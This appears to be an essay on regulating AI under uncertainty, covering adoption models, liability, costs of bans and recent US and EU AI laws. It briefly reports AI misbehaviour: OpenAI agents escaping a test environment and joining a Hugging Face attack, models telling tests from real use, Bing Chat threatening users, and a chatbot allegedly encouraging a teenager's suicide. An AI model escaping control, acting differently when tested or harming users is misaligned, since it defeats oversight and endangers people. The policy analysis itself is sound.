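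Unregulated companies would adopt a new technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong industries first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax that differs by industry would correct both mistakes, but a government would need to know a great deal to set it. A cruder policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk looks low enough.

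The 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman got the starting chance of 20 per cent by doubling the median answer that AI researchers gave in a survey about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. The most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption. He calls the first kind of learning "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through real-world use of the technology, and sooner the more they use it. Laboratory tests may not show, for instance, how pupils will behave over several years once software can write their essays.

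Extending the earlier example to two years shows why this can reverse the advice. Suppose that each year the technology gains 20 if it is safe and loses 200 if it is dangerous, the chance of danger is 12 per cent, and a year of full use reveals which it is. The first year loses 6.4 on average, so a government that considered only that year would refuse. But in the second year the government can keep the technology if it is safe, gaining another 20, and withdraw it if it is dangerous. This adds 17.6 on average, bringing the total to 11.2. The government should therefore allow the technology despite the expected loss in the first year, because of what it will learn. If nobody can withdraw the technology, the second year also loses 6.4 on average, and the total is −12.8.

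Gans compares how fast a government should adopt a technology at first with how fast it should if it had no way to learn:

| | Use can be undone | Use can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using it | Faster | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a government that would adopt the technology on present evidence. Surprisingly, the chance to learn more can make a pessimistic government move faster, because it may fund a limited trial of a technology it would otherwise never use, in the hope of good news.

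Both models seem right about different technologies. Nobody would want to learn about mirror bacteria by doing, because the first mistake might be impossible to recover from. The two-year example assumes that the government survives a loss of 200 in the first year and can act on what it has learned in the second. That is a fair assumption for software that marks school essays, but AI agents are harder to place. In July 2026, OpenAI learned by running its agents that they could break out of a test environment. The damage was limited, so learning by doing worked on that occasion, but nobody knew beforehand that it would be limited.

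### Technology speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period. Both scaling up and waiting reveal something about whether it is good or bad for society, and the two kinds of evidence can interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for many years. The other main assumptions are:

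- The company can raise the level of the technology but never lower it.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator can't tell how much more.
- The company is keener on risk than society is, either because others bear part of the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator could use a tax, a fixed ceiling or something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", which caps how far the technology may go in each period and moves as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only the information it has. Suppose it would allow a product in ten cities this year and thirty next year if nothing goes wrong. It would then set the limits at ten and thirty. If something does go wrong in the first ten cities, next year's limit may stay at ten.

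Their first theorem is that no policy gives a better worst-case guarantee than the cap, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk (within the assumptions above). If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own plan. And a company subject to the cap never does worse for society than that plan, because it will stay below the cap only if it has a reason to hold back, such as bad news from its own tests. Since the company likes risk more than society does, any such reason should make society hold back too. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to discover it.

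The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to its policy. A company may ignore a policy that it expects the regulator to change later. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that gives the same guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. If a policy also paid the company for growing up to the cap, for example, the regulator would later have reason to withdraw the payment, because the company would then be more willing to stop early if it learned something worrying.

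These results concern the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. The model also has a single company and a regulator that can enforce any cap. It leaves out competing companies and countries, the source of most of the difficulty with AI. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave where the limits should be, and who should decide, to democratic debate. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days after training each frontier model looks a little like a speed limit, except that the company sets it for itself.

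With hindsight, they think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI was premature, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The version of their paper that says this is dated 2 June 2026, and OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face the following month. That kind of news should tighten an adaptive limit, and could have done so at once if a limit had existed, though it doesn't prove the letter was right about 2023.

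A third group of economists, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), would make testing part of the rule. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each one believes. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to release an AI system at once or test it in a sandbox, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. American law has treated new medicines in a similar way since 1962.

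### Why not wait and make people pay for the harm?

A government could also leave a technology unregulated and make its owners pay for any damage. A company that expects to pay the full cost of an accident has a reason to prevent one, and no official has to predict the harm. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell compared this approach with safety regulation and identified four considerations for choosing between them.

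Liability leaves decisions about safety to the company, which usually understands its own product better than a regulator does. A rule based on poor information will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with the accidents that happen. The case for regulation is stronger when a company may be unable to pay for the harm, or may escape a lawsuit because the harm takes decades to appear or nobody can trace it, as with lead from exhaust pipes.

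Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The accident would do $500 million of damage, so the safeguard prevents $5 million of expected harm and is clearly worth having. But the company owns only $50 million and can't lose more than that. To the company, the safeguard saves 1 per cent of $50 million, or half a million, and it won't buy it. In general, a company that cares only about money will take a precaution if

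fall in the chance of an accident × the smaller of the harm and its assets > cost of the precaution

Once a harm exceeds a company's assets, liability gives the company no extra reason to avoid a harm ten times worse. Compulsory insurance can cover some larger harms, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. If everyone died, there would be no court to award damages and nobody to receive them. The owners would die too, which gives them a reason to be careful, but their self-interest accounts for only a few of the billions of deaths.

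For an advanced AI system or an engineered virus, Shavell's considerations support both liability and regulation. The laboratory knows far more than the government, which favors liability, but it could never pay for the worst outcome, which favors regulation. The laboratory's inability to pay seems decisive for the catastrophe itself. Its greater knowledge is still a reason to avoid making the regulations too detailed, and Shavell thought that it often makes sense to use both approaches.

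In a 2024 article on AI, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed extending liability by having courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents when the same conduct also risked a catastrophe that nobody could pay for. Suppose a type of failure has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a minor accident and a 1 in a million chance of causing a disaster that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million. If a court can collect only after a minor accident, it should add 100 times that, or $100 million, to the ordinary damages. On average, the company then pays for the risk it has created, and the court can collect without waiting for a disaster that might destroy the legal system.

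Making companies pay extra damages for minor accidents that could have been catastrophes would give them a financial reason to take near misses seriously, including those the public tends to ignore. But a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never occurred, and the extra damages could be far larger than the ordinary ones. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so such awards would probably need a new law. The scheme also fails if no minor accidents happen first, or if their causes differ from the catastrophe's.

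Liability can also discourage useful work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after courts seemed likely to extend product liability. Some patients probably went without devices that would have helped them, although a fall in patents doesn't necessarily mean an equal fall in useful implants.

### What early prohibition costs

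Banning a safe technology also does harm, and the people it harms are as hard to identify as those a good ban saves. Someone who dies because a medicine was never developed would not know to blame a regulator. In the earlier example, one in twenty technologies is dangerous on average, and banning all twenty avoids a loss of 200 but gives up benefits of 380. If the dangerous one would cause a loss of 1,000 instead, the same bans would do more good than harm. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst case is, which is what forecasters of new dangers know least about.

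After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its nuclear reactors as a precaution against another accident. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, electricity prices rose, and people heated their homes less. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that more people died in cold weather because of the higher prices than had died because of the accident. Most deaths linked to the accident resulted from the evacuation, which was also a precaution. The estimate leaves out any accidents the shutdown may have prevented, and it depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed in those years. It still comes close to demonstrating Sunstein's point that a precaution against one risk can create another.

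Forecasts of danger can also be wrong. Berg and his colleagues overestimated the risk from recombinant DNA, but their mistake did fairly little harm because research soon resumed under guidelines. It would have done much more harm if a law had stopped the research altogether, because the evidence that corrected it came partly from that research. A ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show it to be unnecessary, and this danger is greatest where people learn mainly by doing.

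Established companies can also use precaution to their advantage. Sunstein notes that European farmers invoked it to keep out American competitors, who were far more likely to grow genetically modified crops. Even a rule that applies equally to everyone may favour large companies. If a safety test costs $50 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford it, while a small rival may give up. David Sacks made a similar complaint about the AI companies' plan for a pause. But a selfish motive doesn't make a rule wrong. DuPont had commercial reasons to support international limits on CFCs, and the limits were still a good idea.

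Lawmakers can reduce these drawbacks by writing into a ban what evidence would end it, who must produce that evidence, and when someone must review it. An expiry date helps prevent a ban from staying in force after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. But it also gives opponents of a good ban a fixed day on which to defeat it, and the balloon ban of 1899 lapsed in much this way.

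## What rules on AI have been made without a catastrophe to point to?

Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes that have not happened. California has also passed two laws on chatbots after parents blamed the programs for their children's deaths. Governor Gavin Newsom decided whether to sign or veto all the Californian bills, so comparing them is a fairly good test of what difference identifiable victims make.

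Anyone drafting such a law faces the "evidence dilemma" described in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm, while those that act early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm. Bad rules can then become hard to change, as Collingridge worried a technology would.

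The evidence is much better for some dangers than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's ability to find security flaws. For dangers that depend on future abilities, researchers rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Laboratory studies are getting harder to trust because models can more often distinguish tests from real use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it. Five months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment. The company regained control, so the judgment wasn't wrong, but it was closer to being wrong than a reader might have assumed.

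### Laws against catastrophes

State senator Scott Wiener made the best-known early attempt in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety before release, as The Hill reported. It would also have required them to be able to switch off any model under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

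Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people were already trying to do the things he feared, such as shutting down the electric grid or building chemical weapons. His question was whether AI would make these things easier. He was arguing from analogous harm. Several of California's members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, replied in a letter to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models.

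Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he would not accept a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, presumably evidence about where the technology is heading.

He also objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. His other objection was that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model where mistakes would matter. The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one. Much of Silicon Valley also opposed the bill, and that opposition may have influenced his decision more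 than he admitted in his message.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature turned these recommendations into SB 53, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). No AI catastrophe occurred between the veto and the signing, and the evidence changed much less than the bill's demands did.

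Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Brookings, a Washington research institute, lists the other main duties. Developers must review the framework every year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it that includes the results of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

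New York's RAISE Act changed in the same direction. The original bill would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The legislature later repealed that text and replaced it with one much closer to California's, dropping the ban on deployment. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the new maximum fines at $1 million and $3 million.

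In the amended act, New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars the developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The developer only has to file the required information and pay its share of the costs, although the rule looks like a licence. The act's sponsors cited no past catastrophe, at least in the closing findings that the New York State Senate published with it, where they asked developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

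The two states define catastrophic risk in the same way, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* points out. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) sets out the ways this could happen:

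- The model gives someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A disaster just above this threshold could kill fewer people than Elixir Sulfanilamide did in 1937. These laws are anticipatory, but society would survive many of the events they cover and could learn from them. The laws don't depend on anyone believing that AI could end humanity.

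The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", which the act uses to mean "risks of large-scale harm", according to Bengio and colleagues. The act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York. Developers must evaluate these models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Commission can impose fines and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn from the European market.

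American legislators have so far treated a predicted catastrophe as enough reason to make companies write plans and file reports, but not to stop them from releasing a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this choice, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that each company writes the framework it has to follow, including the thresholds for danger. This is a little like letting drivers choose their own alcohol limits and having the police check only that they keep to them. Publishing the frameworks helps because outsiders can at least compare companies' limits.

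### Laws after reported deaths

Supporters of SB 243, Senator Steve Padilla's bill on companion chatbots, could point to the deaths of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that made it, appeared with Padilla at a press conference and testified at several hearings. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him to end his life, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 and the Senate passed it 33 to 3, according to *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Padilla's office. Newsom signed it two weeks after he signed SB 53.

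The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if they might reasonably think otherwise. The company may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing suicidal content and directing users in danger to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

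Even this bill lost two provisions that an earlier analysis for the California Legislature had described: independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. But the legislature returned to the subject within a year, and Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. A picture in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother, Maria, at the event with a photograph of her son.

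*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the new act replaces the earlier protections for minors with stricter ones. Companies must either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. Companies that allow children must assess a new chatbot's risks before releasing it, undergo independent audits, and turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations by default. If a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide, the company must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. OpenAI supported the bill, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

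| Rule | Main demands | Evidence behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety tests before release, ability to shut a model down | Attacks people already attempt, which AI might make easier | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports | An expert group's recommendations | In force since January 2026 |
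| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, plus registration | Foreseeable risks | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, systemic-risk rules (EU) | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Possible large-scale harm | Enforcement powers due from August 2026 |
| SB 243 (California) | Suicide protocols, disclosure, breaks for minors | Reported deaths and lawsuits | In force since January 2026 |
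| SB 1119 (California) | Age checks, risk assessments, audits | The same, above all Raine's death | Most duties start in July 2027 |

By the standard of the Grand Rapids study, the sponsors' evidence on chatbots was thin. They relied on a few cases, some of them still allegations in a lawsuit. Such cases can't show how often chatbots contribute to suicide, or how often they help someone who would otherwise have had nobody to talk to. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley who supported SB 243, argued partly by analogy. She cited research linking social media addiction to a higher risk of suicide among minors, and said companion chatbots appeared to be at least as addictive. SB 243 may itself produce better figures, because it requires companies to report every year from July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services.

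The deaths supplied identifiable victims, as in the campaign against drink-driving, but nothing like statistical proof. The chatbot rules then became stricter within a year, while the two American bills on catastrophic risk lost their toughest provisions before becoming law. Identifiable victims probably explain part of the difference, but the chatbot rules also protect children, who get special treatment in many areas of law. Complying with these rules also costs a large company little compared with delaying its most valuable model, which may be why OpenAI could support Adam's Law.

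### How much proof should a rule need?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes Lofgren's letter and Newsom's veto, among others. It argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant evidence and choose what to publish. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers even advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents may help someone sue them. A company may therefore be worse off if it investigates its own product thoroughly.

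The available evidence is also skewed towards what researchers can easily measure. For example, they can train a language model not to make openly prejudiced remarks and confirm that it has stopped, but subtler prejudices persist in its associations and are harder to test for. Researchers have no data at all on harms without precedent.

Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They print three unlabelled quotations, one from testimony on smoking in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change and one from Lofgren's letter, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this proves little, because people who sincerely want evidence use much the same words as people who are stalling.

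Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with an AI system, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a company may put in food. A process rule governs how developers do their work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason not to postpone a process rule, because making companies investigate and report is more useful when less is known.

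They list 15 such measures, including registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have since put roughly seven of them into law in at least one American state.

The best case for a stricter standard starts from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, quoted by Casper and colleagues. It argues that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard if governments pursue "highly committal policy". One good reason is that legislators who don't know how a harm will come about may regulate the wrong thing. SB 1047 singled out models that were large and expensive to train. But Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements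 have come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training and from extra computing power while a model is in use. A law based only on initial training will miss more of the danger as that trend continues. Newsom's objection about smaller models looks stronger now than in 2024, although it applies equally to the RAISE Act, which covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

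Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risks", or how much more dangerous it is than the computer systems people already have. If a novice could get the same instructions for a weapon from a library, stopping a chatbot from giving them would achieve little. Casado has money at stake, and Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who signed the Bommasani article had ties to companies that the article didn't disclose. These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

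A little arithmetic shows that both sides can be right about different rules. Let L be the damage from a disaster, f the fraction by which a rule lowers its probability, and K the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if the probability of the disaster is above

K / (f × L)

Much of the dispute over standards of proof is about how bad the worst case would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would do $100 billion in damage. A reporting rule that costs $10 million a year and prevents a tenth of such disasters is worthwhile if the yearly chance of one is above 0.1 per cent. A licensing system that costs $2 billion a year in delays and prevents half of them is worthwhile only if the chance is above 4 per cent. Someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent should therefore support the first rule and oppose the second. But if the disaster would do $10 trillion in damage, the threshold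 for licensing falls to 0.04 per cent, and the same person should support both.

The two camps are closer than their dispute suggests. Bommasani and his co-signatories also call for a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group doesn't specify what regulators should do about any of them. Casper and colleagues don't demand any bans.

However, process rules such as incident reporting can only produce evidence that exists. In New York, critical safety incidents include losing control of a model or having one stolen, if this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they escaped in July 2026, so their escape would not have qualified under either heading. A law worded this way may be better at recording casualties than near misses, which airlines learn from.

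New York also exempts the incident reports from its public records law. Casper and colleagues want the authorities to have full documents and the public to have redacted ones, much as NASA keeps anonymous reports from pilots in a public database. Secrecy may make companies more open with the authorities, and it keeps details of security flaws from attackers, but the public can hardly come to disapprove of something it never hears about.

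### Is a social norm forming as well?

Many Americans are worried about AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. It also reports a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

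None of this is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A person can think AI is moving too fast without expecting anyone to slow down or thinking less of those who don't. To find out whether a norm exists, a pollster would have to ask whether people expect AI companies to hold back, whether they think most other people expect it, and whether they would be ashamed of a friend who took a job training the most powerful models. The answers that matter most would come from the few thousand people who train these models, and a national poll reaches hardly any of them.

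Some people worried about AI have publicly called for rules. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people backed when it began in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. The hacking of Hugging Face renewed such demands, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that technology and government leaders were again calling for curbs.

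Signing a statement takes little effort, but it shows other people what the signatory expects of them, and norms depend on people knowing this. Governments have been slower, and in Geneva that November they couldn't even agree that rules on autonomous weapons would be binding. The superintelligence statement also has the same weakness as the early norm against editing embryos, which is that its prohibition would be only temporary.

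Some developers have changed their behaviour, which is better evidence. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, Bengio and colleagues report. These companies took on a burden because of a harm that had not occurred. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of ability in cybersecurity and that it would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As the headline implies, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had to reassure investors as well as governments.

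OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so a single company that broke the norm could undo it.

The most recent case is in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms, neither of which affected any system in use. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and this time they withheld the details. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. They had also told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose.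 They described no immediate threat to the public.

The companies are showing restraint before any harm occurs, but only in what they share. They defended continuing the research, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Their restraint also extends an old norm among security researchers, who have long given the owners of a flawed system time to repair it before publishing. The companies didn't have to persuade anyone that broken encryption would be harmful, and newer standards without these weaknesses already exist. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.
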